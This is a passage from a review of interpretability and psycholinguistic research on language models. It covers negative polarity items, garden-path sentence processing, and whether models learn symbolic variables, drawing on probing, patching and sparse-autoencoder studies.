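Doan and colleagues do not address the other part of natural logic, the relation between a general word and a specific one. They count two events as matching only if the subject, verb and object are identical. Given "No one visited PlaceA", their hypothesis therefore predicts that the truth of "John visited PlaceA" "cannot be determined". The claim is in fact false, and recognizing this requires the downward inference that natural logic describes. They do not claim to have found a complete natural logic, so "partly"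 is still the right verdict.

### One condition for "any" or several

We can say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". "Any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, words that need a suitable context, typically a negative one. They also appear in sentences with no obvious negation, such as "If the dancers see any mistakes, they will stop" and "Only the boys had ever left".

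In 1979, William Ladusaw proposed that these contexts are all downward entailing (another term for downward monotone). The theory is attractive because it gives "no", "rarely" and "if" a shared property, when they otherwise have little to do with each other. It also has some support from psychology. People who find the inference from "Mary didn't eat cookies" to "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies" more convincing also tend to find "Mary didn't eat any cookies" more acceptable.

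Questions are difficult to explain with the theory. "Did the boy ever listen?" is fine, but it is not obvious what it would mean for a question to be downward entailing. Contexts that are neither upward nor downward entailing are also difficult to explain. Alexandropoulou, Bylinina and Nouwen tested people's judgments of "any" with various quantifiers and found that reasoning about the situation affected its acceptability in these contexts. They also found differences between the quantifiers that create them.

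Frans Zwarts and Anastasia Giannakidou replaced the single condition with a scale of increasingly demanding ones:

- A nonveridical context does not commit the speaker to the truth of what is inside it. "Did the boy listen?" does not imply that he did.
- A downward entailing context allows a specific word to replace a general one, as described above.
- In an anti-additive context, "or" can be split into two statements. "No student sang or danced" means that no student sang and no student danced. "Few" does not allow this, because few students may have sung and few may have danced although many did one or the other.
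- An antimorphic context also allows a split with "and". If it is not the case that Mary both sang and danced, then either she didn't sing or she didn't dance.

Each negative polarity item has a minimum requirement on this scale, and it can appear in any context that meets or exceeds it. But the scale does not fit all the facts either. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *NPIs Aren’t Exactly Easy*, use a classification by the linguist Jack Hoeksema, who compared eight items in nine contexts:

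| Item | Where it can appear |
|---|---|
| "any" ("any harm"), "ever" | all nine contexts |
| "any" before a comparative ("any better"), "remotely" | all except superlatives |
| "yet" | all except "which" questions and relative clauses after "all" |
| "anymore", "squat" | negation and relative clauses after "the only" |
| "exactly" ("haven't exactly been getting good grades") | negation only |

If items fall on a single scale, then one of any two should be able to appear in every context where the other can. "Yet" and the "any" of "any better" break this pattern, because "yet" can appear with superlatives but not after "all", while the reverse is true of "any better".

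### A shared signal in an LSTM

The first evidence from inside a network favoured a uniform account. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of nine kinds of context, they used a version that allows a negative polarity item ("A lady rarely ever") and a similar one that does not ("A lady sometimes ever"). A probe on the activation just before the item told the two versions apart with 97% accuracy.

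Training a probe on eight kinds of context and testing it on the ninth showed how far the contexts shared a signal. Accuracy on the held-out kind was 97% for "no" and over 90% for four other kinds, but only 66% for superlatives. The model therefore encoded most of the contexts in a similar way, with some differences.

The probe would also have worked if the model had encoded only that "any" could come next. To test this, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence with a negative polarity item from the training text and trained new models. A probe on these models still reached 95%, so the distinction does not depend on having "any" or "ever" in the training text.

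They also compared the probe's weights with the weights that the LSTM uses to predict each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The median rank of the 11 negative polarity items by similarity was 9, whereas it would be about 25,000 if the two were unrelated. For a probe trained only on simple questions such as "Did the boy ever listen?", the median rank was 14,124, so the model seemed to treat these questions differently.

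In a final experiment, they removed negative polarity items from one kind of context at a time in the training data. A model that had never seen "any" or "ever" in an embedded question still preferred the right version 83% of the time, compared with 85% after ordinary training. For conditionals, accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. The model could apply what it had learned to new contexts, though it also relied on familiar combinations of words.

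These retraining experiments are good evidence for a shared category, but weaker evidence that the category is monotonicity, because Jumelet and colleagues did not test whether the models draw the right inferences. They labelled contexts "downward" if "any" is acceptable in them, including questions, which are the main reason to prefer Giannakidou's broader condition. A model that had learned that condition might have passed the same tests. Jumelet and colleagues also did not change any activations, so they did not show directly that the model uses the signal to predict "any".

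### Uneven behaviour and different components

DeCarlo and colleagues tested 89 transformers, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, against Hoeksema's classification. They measured how much each context raised the probability of an item compared with a plain statement such as "Laws have done any harm". Agreement with the classification varied widely. For models that predict the next word, the correlation with the human judgments was generally above 0.5 in conditionals and "whether" questions, but near zero in "which" questions.

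The pattern across items did not match the theoretical scale. The models generally did better on items that appear in many contexts, such as "ever", but they also did well on "exactly", which appears in only one of the nine contexts, perhaps because a word that requires real negation is easy to learn. This unevenness does not rule out a single mechanism, because a model might have one and still fail to detect some of the contexts that should trigger it, just as it might have a general mechanism for gaps and fail to detect a cleft.

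Kumon and Yanaka looked for a shared mechanism across eight contexts for "any" and "ever", including "if", "no", "only" and superlatives. They used the patching method that had revealed shared attention heads for questions and clefts, but here the important components varied. With "no", information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. In conditionals and superlatives, the highest-scoring attention and MLP blocks at the last word were different. Kumon and Yanaka concluded that there is no single shared mechanism, and suggested that this may be because each context combines syntax and meaning in its own way.

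The contrast with filler-gap dependencies is informative, because Kumon and Yanaka found shared mechanisms for those with the same method. But they report results for negative polarity items only for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also had to score these items slightly differently, by comparing the probability of "any" across two sentences instead of comparing "any" with "some". They base their conclusion on how the scores are distributed over the network, but they set no threshold for how similar two distributions must be to count as one mechanism.

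Their finding and that of Jumelet and colleagues may both be right. "No" is a single word, a superlative is marked by an ending or a word such as "most", and a simple question is marked by its word order, so a model probably uses different components to recognise them. Those components could still write the same signal into the residual stream, like the shared signal that the probes found in the LSTM just before "any". The results may also differ because the two studies used different kinds of network.

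Researchers could test this with the method Boguraev and colleagues used for questions and clefts. They would learn a direction from sentences with "no" and check whether it makes "any" more likely in conditionals and after "only". None of these studies applied the method to negative polarity items. Kumon and Yanaka patched only between sentences of the same construction, so they could not have detected a signal that different constructions share but produce in different ways.

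### Does a uniform theory need a uniform mechanism?

If further work confirms that models have a separate mechanism for each context, this would not refute Ladusaw's theory. The theory describes where "any" may occur, which places it at Marr's computational level. A speaker who had learned a separate rule for each context could produce exactly the sentences the theory allows, and the theory would still be right about what those contexts have in common. Questions and "exactly three" are a more serious problem for the theory because they concern which sentences allow "any".

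People also seem to apply the rule imperfectly, sometimes reacting to a negative word in the wrong place. They often accept "The lawyer that no client trusted has ever won a case" at first, although "no" is inside the relative clause and does not license "ever". Linguists do not usually treat these errors as evidence against the rule, so it would be odd to treat a language model's procedure as evidence against it.

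Evidence from causal interpretability can bear on the theory once someone adds a claim about processing, for example that speakers accept "any" because they have worked out that the context is downward entailing. This claim is plausible for humans because people's inferences are linked to their judgments of "any". If a model had no mechanism shared between inference and judgments of "any", it would not work as the claim describes, but people still might.

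It is also unclear that separate mechanisms would favour Zwarts and Giannakidou. They propose different conditions for different items, not for different contexts, so "any" has a single condition on their account too, though a weaker one than Ladusaw's. Kumon and Yanaka tested only "any" and "ever", because no other items could appear in all eight of their contexts. If the two theories were about procedures, Kumon and Yanaka's result would count equally against both.

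To distinguish the theories, researchers would have to compare items with different requirements. After "I wonder whether", for example, "any" is acceptable but "exactly" is not. If a model follows something like the scale, a direction learned from "whether" questions should raise the probability of "any" but not of "exactly", while one learned from "not" should raise both. Testing whether the model uses monotonicity itself would require testing inference too. If it does, changing the direction that makes "any" acceptable should also change the model's predictions about whether a statement about animals entails one about dogs.

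## Misleading sentences: one reading at a time or several

The disputes so far have mostly been about the knowledge behind finished sentences, but another is about how readers interpret a sentence before they finish it. Most readers stumble over "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", although it is grammatical. At first, they take the lamb to be what the girl attacked. But "remained" needs a subject, which can only be "the lamb", so the sentence doesn't specify what the girl attacked. A comma after "attacked" would prevent the mistake. Linguists call these garden-path sentences, from the idiom "to lead someone down the garden path", meaning to mislead them.

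In serial theories, the reader builds only one analysis, here the one in which the lamb is the object. This analysis fails at "remained", and the reader has to repair it or start again, which takes time. In parallel theories, the reader keeps several analyses at once, each weighted by how likely it is, and "remained" shifts the weight from one to another. In some intermediate theories, the reader keeps only a few analyses.

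Surprisal theory instead concerns difficulty, and holds that the effort a word requires is proportional to its surprisal, so less predictable words take more effort. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the reader keeps every possible analysis and so needs no separate repair. Each new word rules some analyses out, and the effort of redistributing their probability equals the word's surprisal.

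The number of readings a reader keeps matters even if surprisal theory is right. Suppose the object reading of "the lamb" has a probability of 0.8 and the subject reading 0.2, and "remained" has a probability of 0.004 under the object reading and 0.5 under the subject reading. A reader who keeps both gives "remained" a probability of 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.10, which is a surprisal of 3.3 bits. For a reader who keeps only the object reading, the surprisal is 8.0 bits. With the comma, only the subject reading is possible and the surprisal is 1 bit. The misleading version thus adds 2.3 bits of surprisal for a reader who keeps both readings and 7 bits for a reader who keeps only the object reading. Maina-Kilaas and Levy use these probabilities in their simulations. They prove that keeping fewer readings raises the average surprisal, and show that the rise is larger for words that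 favour an unlikely reading.

Most experiments use three types of garden-path sentence, listed here from hardest to easiest:

| Type | Misleading version | Clear version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm |
| Missing object | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm |
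| Embedded clause | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm |

The order comes from *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,000 people read such sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each word. The garden-path effect is the extra reading time from "remained" onwards in the misleading version.

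### Features for two readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the two readings inside a transformer. This early work used small models, mainly a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with a repeat on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They cut each sentence off while it was still ambiguous, as in "After the politician signed the bill", and compared two continuations. A comma makes "the bill" the object of "signed", while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause.

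Pythia gave the comma the higher probability, so it followed the misleading reading. After "The guitarist knew the song", it gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop, which fits the finding that people have the least trouble with embedded clauses. Hanna and Mueller left reduced relatives out of the later analyses because neither continuation was likely.

They then used sparse autoencoders, introduced in the section on languages, to break the activations into features. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference between the two continuations. The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, made up a feature circuit. The circuit in Pythia had 65 features for missing objects and 155 for embedded clauses, and the researchers labelled them all by hand.

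Many features in the upper layers tracked grammar. One was active on nouns that are objects or follow a preposition, another at places where a subordinate clause could end, and a third on subjects of embedded clauses. Most features in the lower layers only detected particular words. One of these was active on "the" and influenced the model's choice, even though "the" is equally compatible with both readings. Other features had no clear meaning. The model's preference thus came from both syntax and shallow cues.

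To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features while the model ran. In sentences like the one about the politician, they switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". This made "was" Pythia's more likely continuation. The opposite change made a full stop more likely after "The guitarist knew the song", and changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results also held for nearly 16,000 further sentences.

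In Gemma, the intervention on embedded clauses gave a less clear result. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to a billionth. The full stop was the more likely of the two, but both were so unlikely that the model may have been predicting something else.

The circuits are also far from complete. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the full model's preference each circuit reproduces by itself, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Pythia, the scores were 0.20 for embedded clauses and 3.48 for missing objects. The second circuit exaggerated the preference more than threefold, probably because it lacked features that favour the misleading reading. In Gemma, the scores were 0.07 and 0.23. Sparse features may also not be the best units for this purpose. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that standard sparse features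 grouped the words of sentences like "The old man the boat" by the misleading reading, while another method recovered the correct reading from the same Gemma model.

### Signs that both readings are active

In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active. Hanna and Mueller concluded that the models represent both readings at once. They also trained a probe to predict whether the noun depends on the verb, as an object does. The probe gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last.

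The probe is weak evidence, because it also gave some probability to readings that unambiguous sentences rule out. The features are better evidence, since changing them changed the model's predictions. But Hanna and Mueller measured the features' activity only in ambiguous sentences. If the object features were just as active in "After the politician arrived the bill", where the bill cannot be an object, their activity would not show that the model represented that reading. Hanna and Mueller also point out that even if both readings are present, the model may have no mechanism for making them compete.

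They also asked what happens to the readings once the sentence is complete. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 83.3% of such questions correctly for embedded clauses and 70.9% for missing objects, while Pythia gave the same answer to every question. If the model repaired its first analysis, the features that had distinguished the readings should have helped produce the answers, but hardly any did. The circuits for reading and for answering shared 0% of their features for embedded clauses and 0.2% for missing objects, and changing the reading features barely affected accuracy.

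The model also did not seem to build a new syntactic analysis for the question. The most influential features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some were active on phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller therefore found no repair or human-like reanalysis, but their circuits reproduced so little of Gemma's behaviour that they could easily have missed some shared features.

### What is left of the abandoned reading

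*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) examined 24 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. It builds on a 2006 experiment in which people read a sentence like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Participants gave the verb an object in 33.6% of cases, compared with 29.1% when the first sentence had a comma after "hunted", so the reading they had given up still influenced what they said next.

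The models showed a similar effect. Ding compared the probabilities of "While the nurse washed the baby," and "While the nurse washed, the baby", controlling for the missing comma and the choice of verb. The misleading sentence roughly doubled the odds that the baby would be the object of "washed". This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer.

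A transformer computes its activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and it never revises them. When it processes later words, it can still use those activations through attention, or it can use the activations from "ran" onwards, which can take the correct reading into account. Ding used activation patching to test which it uses. Replacing the activations at "the deer" with those from the comma version removed most of the effect on average, and almost all of it in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations from "ran" onwards left the effect intact.

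Those later activations had a separate effect. In most models, the more surprising "ran" was, the less surprising the disambiguating word was in a later garden-path sentence. The models therefore stored traces of both readings at different words.

Ding's results also support Hanna and Mueller's finding that answering questions about a sentence is separate from processing it. The models often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but sentences that drew more yes answers did not affect the next sentence more strongly.

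### Limiting the number of readings

None of this predicts how long a person would take to read the sentence. For reduced relatives, Huang and colleagues found that people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words in the misleading version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher in that version, and in ordinary sentences each extra bit added about 2 milliseconds of reading time. Surprisal therefore predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, which is nearly 40 times too small.

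One possible explanation is that language models keep track of more readings than people do, so that the correct one is always available to make "remained" less surprising. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* They could not set the number of readings in a model like GPT-2, which has no explicit analyses to count, so they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. At each word, these models keep only the most probable analyses, up to a limit that the researchers varied from 1 to 1,000.

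Timkey and colleagues trained 20 such models and converted surprisal into reading times using the rate found in ordinary sentences. A tighter limit increased the garden-path effect, which was largest with 2 to 10 analyses. But the effect was smallest with only one, because the model then parsed the clear sentences badly too. In the most extreme test, they removed every analysis with the correct reading, so that the model could only follow the wrong one. The predicted delays were still orders of magnitude shorter than the human ones.

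The limit also failed in ordinary sentences. Surprisal predicted their reading times better when the model kept more analyses, with little improvement beyond about 25. If people had a fixed limit, the same number of analyses should have worked best for both kinds of sentence.

At 2 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 300 milliseconds requires 150 extra bits of surprisal over three words, so those words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less likely. A neural network trained on real text, which contains errors and odd sentences, will hardly ever be that certain. The grammar-based models gave "remained" some probability even when it was ungrammatical under the only reading they had. A parser with strict rules would have given it zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal, so the experiment doesn't rule out every theory that limits the number of analyses.

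It also isn't evidence against serial parsing. In serial theories the delay comes from repair, which these models never do. Timkey and colleagues conclude that some mechanism like repair is probably needed in addition to surprisal. They cite eye-tracking data in which surprisal accounted for the delay when readers did not look back, but greatly underestimated how often they looked back.

### Can surprisal be rescued?

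Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on human reading times for garden-path sentences. They then tested it on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words differed from those in training. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small captured 7% to 19% of the human delay at the word after "remained", depending on the sentence type; afterwards it captured 73% to 83%. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before, so it had not just memorised the garden-path sentences.

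This refutes the claim that no language model's surprisal could come close to matching the human delays. But the probabilities no longer reflect only how often words occur in text. If readers spend time reanalyzing a sentence, the probabilities of a model trained on their reading times can reflect that extra time too. Yoshida and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out reanalysis, and they worry that surprisal theory cannot be refuted if researchers may adjust the probabilities however they like.

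Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, keep the idea that readers revise probabilities but count only revisions about sentence structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so their last words require similar updates, although "table" is much more surprising. This measure put the three types of garden-path sentence in the right order of difficulty, whereas ordinary surprisal predicted that the hardest type would be about as easy as the easiest. The new measure still underestimated the delays, and it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a type are harder.

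### From transformers to readers

Hanna and Mueller investigated how a language model processes ambiguous sentences, whether or not people process them the same way. Timkey and colleagues built a proposed human limitation into a model and compared the model's predictions with reading times. Only the second study tests a claim about people, though it provides little evidence about how an ordinary language model works.

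The signs of parallel readings in transformers are therefore not evidence that people parse in parallel, because a transformer would probably have them whether or not people do. Its training rewards accurate predictions, and the most accurate prediction of the next word is an average over all possible readings, weighted by their probability. A transformer also keeps its activations for every earlier word in the context, so an old reading can remain available by default. People read with limited memory and might do well enough with one reading that is usually right. (A later section discusses how models and people can produce similar behaviour by different procedures.) In garden-path sentences the behaviour also differs, because the word that causes people trouble affects the models far less.

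Evidence about people has to come from experiments on people, but models can help researchers choose which ones to run. Maina-Kilaas and Levy studied a parser that keeps a small random sample of analyses and draws a new sample after each word. Every draw is another chance to lose the correct analysis, so "remained" should be harder to process when the ambiguous part of the sentence is longer, even if the added words are uninformative. A parser that keeps every analysis should show no such effect, and neither should one that picks a single analysis and stays with it. Finding the effect in readers would support the view that people keep a small number of analyses, but not conclusively, because theories in which the preferred reading grows stronger over time also predict it.

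## Abstract rules: symbols or associations

The mechanisms in the previous sections involve categories such as "subject" and "filler", which apply to any word in that role. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether neural networks can use such categories systematically, and about whether people need symbols to do so.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". We should expect this if thought consists of symbols combined by rules, because the same rule produces both sentences. Nothing in the neural networks of the time guaranteed it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not viable models of the mind. Critics replied either that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed or that people were less so (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues,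 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Connectionists held that a mind can rely on learned associations, without separate machinery for symbols.

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules or only associations. The infants heard syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"), and could then tell the familiar pattern from the other one when both were made of new syllables, as in "wo fe wo". An association between "ga" and "ti" couldn't help them do this, because neither syllable appeared in the test. Marcus argued that the infants must have a rule with variables, such as one for ABA that makes the last syllable the same as the first, whatever the first is.

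If a network that learns ABA has the rule in symbolic form, it should apply the rule equally well to any items and represent A the same way whichever item fills that role. If it has only associations between particular items, it should do worse the less the new items resemble familiar ones, and it should have no general representation of A.

### Three stages in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables in 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. (This is not the Yang group that studied the poverty of the stimulus.) Their main task used random tokens, as in a prompt with two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The right answer is "ks", and Llama 3.1 70B solved 95% of such problems.

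Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head produce the answer:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key at the first "iac". The head then copies the first item's place in the example, not the token itself, and this place serves as the variable A. The same happens at the second "ptest", so both tokens now have the label A.
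2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example, find the label A there, and predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer. They find the token in the incomplete example that goes with A, which is "ks", and copy it to the output.

If the examples had followed ABB, the label would have been B and the answer "ixe".

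To separate variables from tokens, Yang and colleagues paired this prompt with an ABB prompt made of the same tokens: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". Both prompts have the same third items and the same answer, "ks", but "ks" is A in the first and B in the second. Patching a head that carries only tokens should therefore have no effect, while patching one that carries the variable should shift the answer from "ks" towards "ixe". To find the retrieval heads, they instead kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens.

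The patching score is equivalent to the odds score used in earlier sections. The table gives approximate scores for the strongest single heads in Llama 3.1 70B. The other columns give the correlations between the similarities among the heads' outputs and the patterns expected for variables and for tokens.

| Heads | Strongest patching score | Match with variables | Match with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
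| Symbol abstraction | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The model has 5,120 attention heads. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

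All nine models outside the GPT-2 family were nearly perfect after ten examples and had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

### How abstract the variables are

A probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. Part of their output is therefore the same whatever the tokens are. But the symbol abstraction heads also carry some information about the tokens, which a pure variable would not.

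The task also requires little abstraction. In ABA and ABB, "A" is always the first item in the example. Yang and colleagues used longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB, to test how symbolic induction heads select the items they attend to. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position in the example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to attend to the same position across examples. A position can still serve as a variable, as an address does in computer memory, but this is a much simpler use of variables than a sentence requires.

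The mechanism was also less uniform when the items had meanings. In one task, the model completed word pairs with a synonym or an antonym. The symbolic induction heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63), whereas the correlation between ABA and ABB was 0.54. The three stages appeared in both tasks, but much of the processing of word pairs seems to depend on the relation between the words.

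*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) independently found the same three stages in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. After one example, Gemma completed 17% of ABA problems correctly. Patching in the activations of all three kinds of head from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%. With no examples, patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The prompt was the same for both rules, so the patched activations determined which rule the model followed.

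Wessel also patched the symbolic induction heads between prompts with no tokens in common, to test directly whether the variable depends on the particular tokens. In Llama, ABA accuracy rose to 83% whether or not the prompts shared tokens. Patching between prompts with no shared tokens had only 69% of the effect of patching between prompts with shared tokens in Gemma, and 52% in Qwen. The variable was therefore almost fully abstract in Llama but only partly abstract in Gemma and Qwen.

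### Keeping track of what goes with what

The third stage works only if the model has recorded that A goes with "ks" in the last example. Psychologists call this binding, and understanding ordinary text requires it too. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to connect Ann with pie, not jam. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models link a name to its attribute by adding the same abstract identifier to the vectors of both.

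A symbol system would look up Ann and return what is bound to her, however long the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three less tidy methods. Suppose the base prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the source into the base, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each method predicts a different result:

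- The positional method looks for the second pair, because Ann was second in the source. In the base this gives "jam".
- The lexical method looks for whatever goes with Ann, which in the base is "ale".
- The reflexive method has already found a pointer to the word "pie", and follows it to "pie" in the base.

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model's answers often came from neighbouring positions, so position seems to indicate only roughly where the answer is. The other two methods are more precise and compensate for this. A formula combining all three predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50).

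Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models need the reflexive method because they never revise their activations for earlier words. After reading "Ann loves pie", a model cannot go back and store "pie" at "Ann", so answering "Who loves pie?" requires a pointer back to the name. The next section describes similar pointers in stories about beliefs. The models do bind names to attributes, but they represent position less precisely than a programmed symbol system would. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best.

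### Roles inside a sentence

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example concerned sentences, and Paul Smolensky offered a reply in 1990 with a way to store symbolic structure in vectors. Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" (1, 3). Adding them gives (3, 4) whoever does the chasing, so the sum loses the difference between the two sentences. Smolensky multiplied each word's vector by a vector for its role, every number by every number, and then added the results. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), this puts the subject in the first column of a grid and the object in the second:

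- "Cats chase dogs" has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3).
- "Dogs chase cats" has the columns (1, 3) and (2, 1).

Smolensky presented this as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn something like it without being designed to. They fitted a formula of this kind, with an extra step that stretches and mixes the grid, to the activations of seven language models. They then replaced the models' activations with the formula's output. In GPT-OSS-20b, this reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

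The formula also let them edit part of a sentence. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as though its input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

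Another test comes closest to testing Fodor and Pylyshyn's point. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences that left out certain combinations of word and role. For example, "scientist" was never the subject. In most cases, the formula still predicted the activations for the missing combinations much better than it could have if the model stored each combination separately. However, the researchers chose the roles in advance, and roles based only on word order also fitted fairly well. Edits provide better evidence for grammatical roles, because those that followed sentence structure worked, while those that followed only word order mostly failed.

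### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks only on ABA and ABB problems. (Webb also worked on the original study.) Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They instead applied the rule to new items by gradually rotating the stored tokens so that the right one reached the output.

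To measure how much a network relied on a variable, Li and Webb replaced the average activation for A with the average for B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the one given by the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the answer switched only 5% of the time, even though the networks could solve new problems. With ten rules, it switched 95% of the time. The networks with two rules also developed the variable, but only when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

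In another experiment, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could learn each token's role without comparing tokens. At test time the roles were reversed. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as an associationist would expect. Networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded, presumably because comparing two tokens is easier than memorising the roles of thousands.

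The network's design mattered much less. Even a plain multilayer perceptron without attention switched its answer 100% of the time when trained on 10,000 tokens, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. How the perceptron represents the variable is unknown.

### Who was right?

Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the models seem to have acquired abstract reasoning only by developing a form of symbol processing. The ablations support this for the models they studied, but it is too strong as a general claim. Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems with hardly any sign of a variable. Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted systematic thought to follow from the design of the mind. In these networks it depended on the training data, and the same transformer learned a variable from varied examples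 and a shortcut from repetitive ones.

A defender of the symbolic theory can reply that a network with variables is just an implementation of a symbol system, like a computer's transistors. But a programmer can ignore the transistors because they implement the system exactly, whereas Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the model more likely implements the three stages only approximately. If so, the symbolic description leaves out some of what determines the answer, such as the traces of token identity and the blurred positions.

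Connectionists can point out that nobody built the variables into the networks. This counts against the claim that a system needs innate machinery for symbols to reason abstractly. It doesn't show that associations between particular items are enough, because the networks that passed the hardest tests had learned something more general. Griffiths and colleagues add that language models learn from data that symbolic systems produced, including grammatical text and computer code. The models might therefore have gotten their variables from the people who wrote the text, in which case their success doesn't explain how people came to have variables.

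Griffiths and colleagues, who include Webb and McCoy, propose to settle the dispute with Marr's levels of analysis. On their view, symbols describe the problems that minds and networks solve, while neural networks give a better account of the procedure for solving them. This fits the evidence that neither people nor models are perfectly systematic. In both, for instance, knowledge about the world interferes with judgments of whether an argument is valid. But symbol abstraction heads and grammatical roles are parts of the procedure, so symbols seem useful for describing it too.

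I would not call either side the winner on this evidence, because the old dispute combined claims that don't have to be true together. A system can use variables that it wasn't born with, and those variables can be general without being exact. This view is worth holding only if some result could count against it, and the best way to look for one is to change the content of the items and see what happens.

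Suppose the examples follow ABA and the incomplete one is "one two". The rule requires "one", but familiar associations favour "three". An exact symbol system would answer "one" as reliably as it answers "ks". If a model makes more mistakes on "one two", patching could show where they arise. If the symbol abstraction heads label these items just as reliably and the association affects only the output, the model has a symbolic mechanism and associations that compete with it. If the labels are less reliable, the variables depend on content from the start, and calling them symbols with some interference would be misleading.

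Yang and colleagues' analysis of errors suggests that Llama's variables were somewhat weaker when it answered wrongly. On wrong answers, the match between its symbolic induction heads and the pattern expected for variables fell from 0.63 to 0.49, and the match for its symbol abstraction heads fell from 0.52 to 0.47. But all the tokens were arbitrary, so this comparison cannot show whether familiar content weakens the variables.

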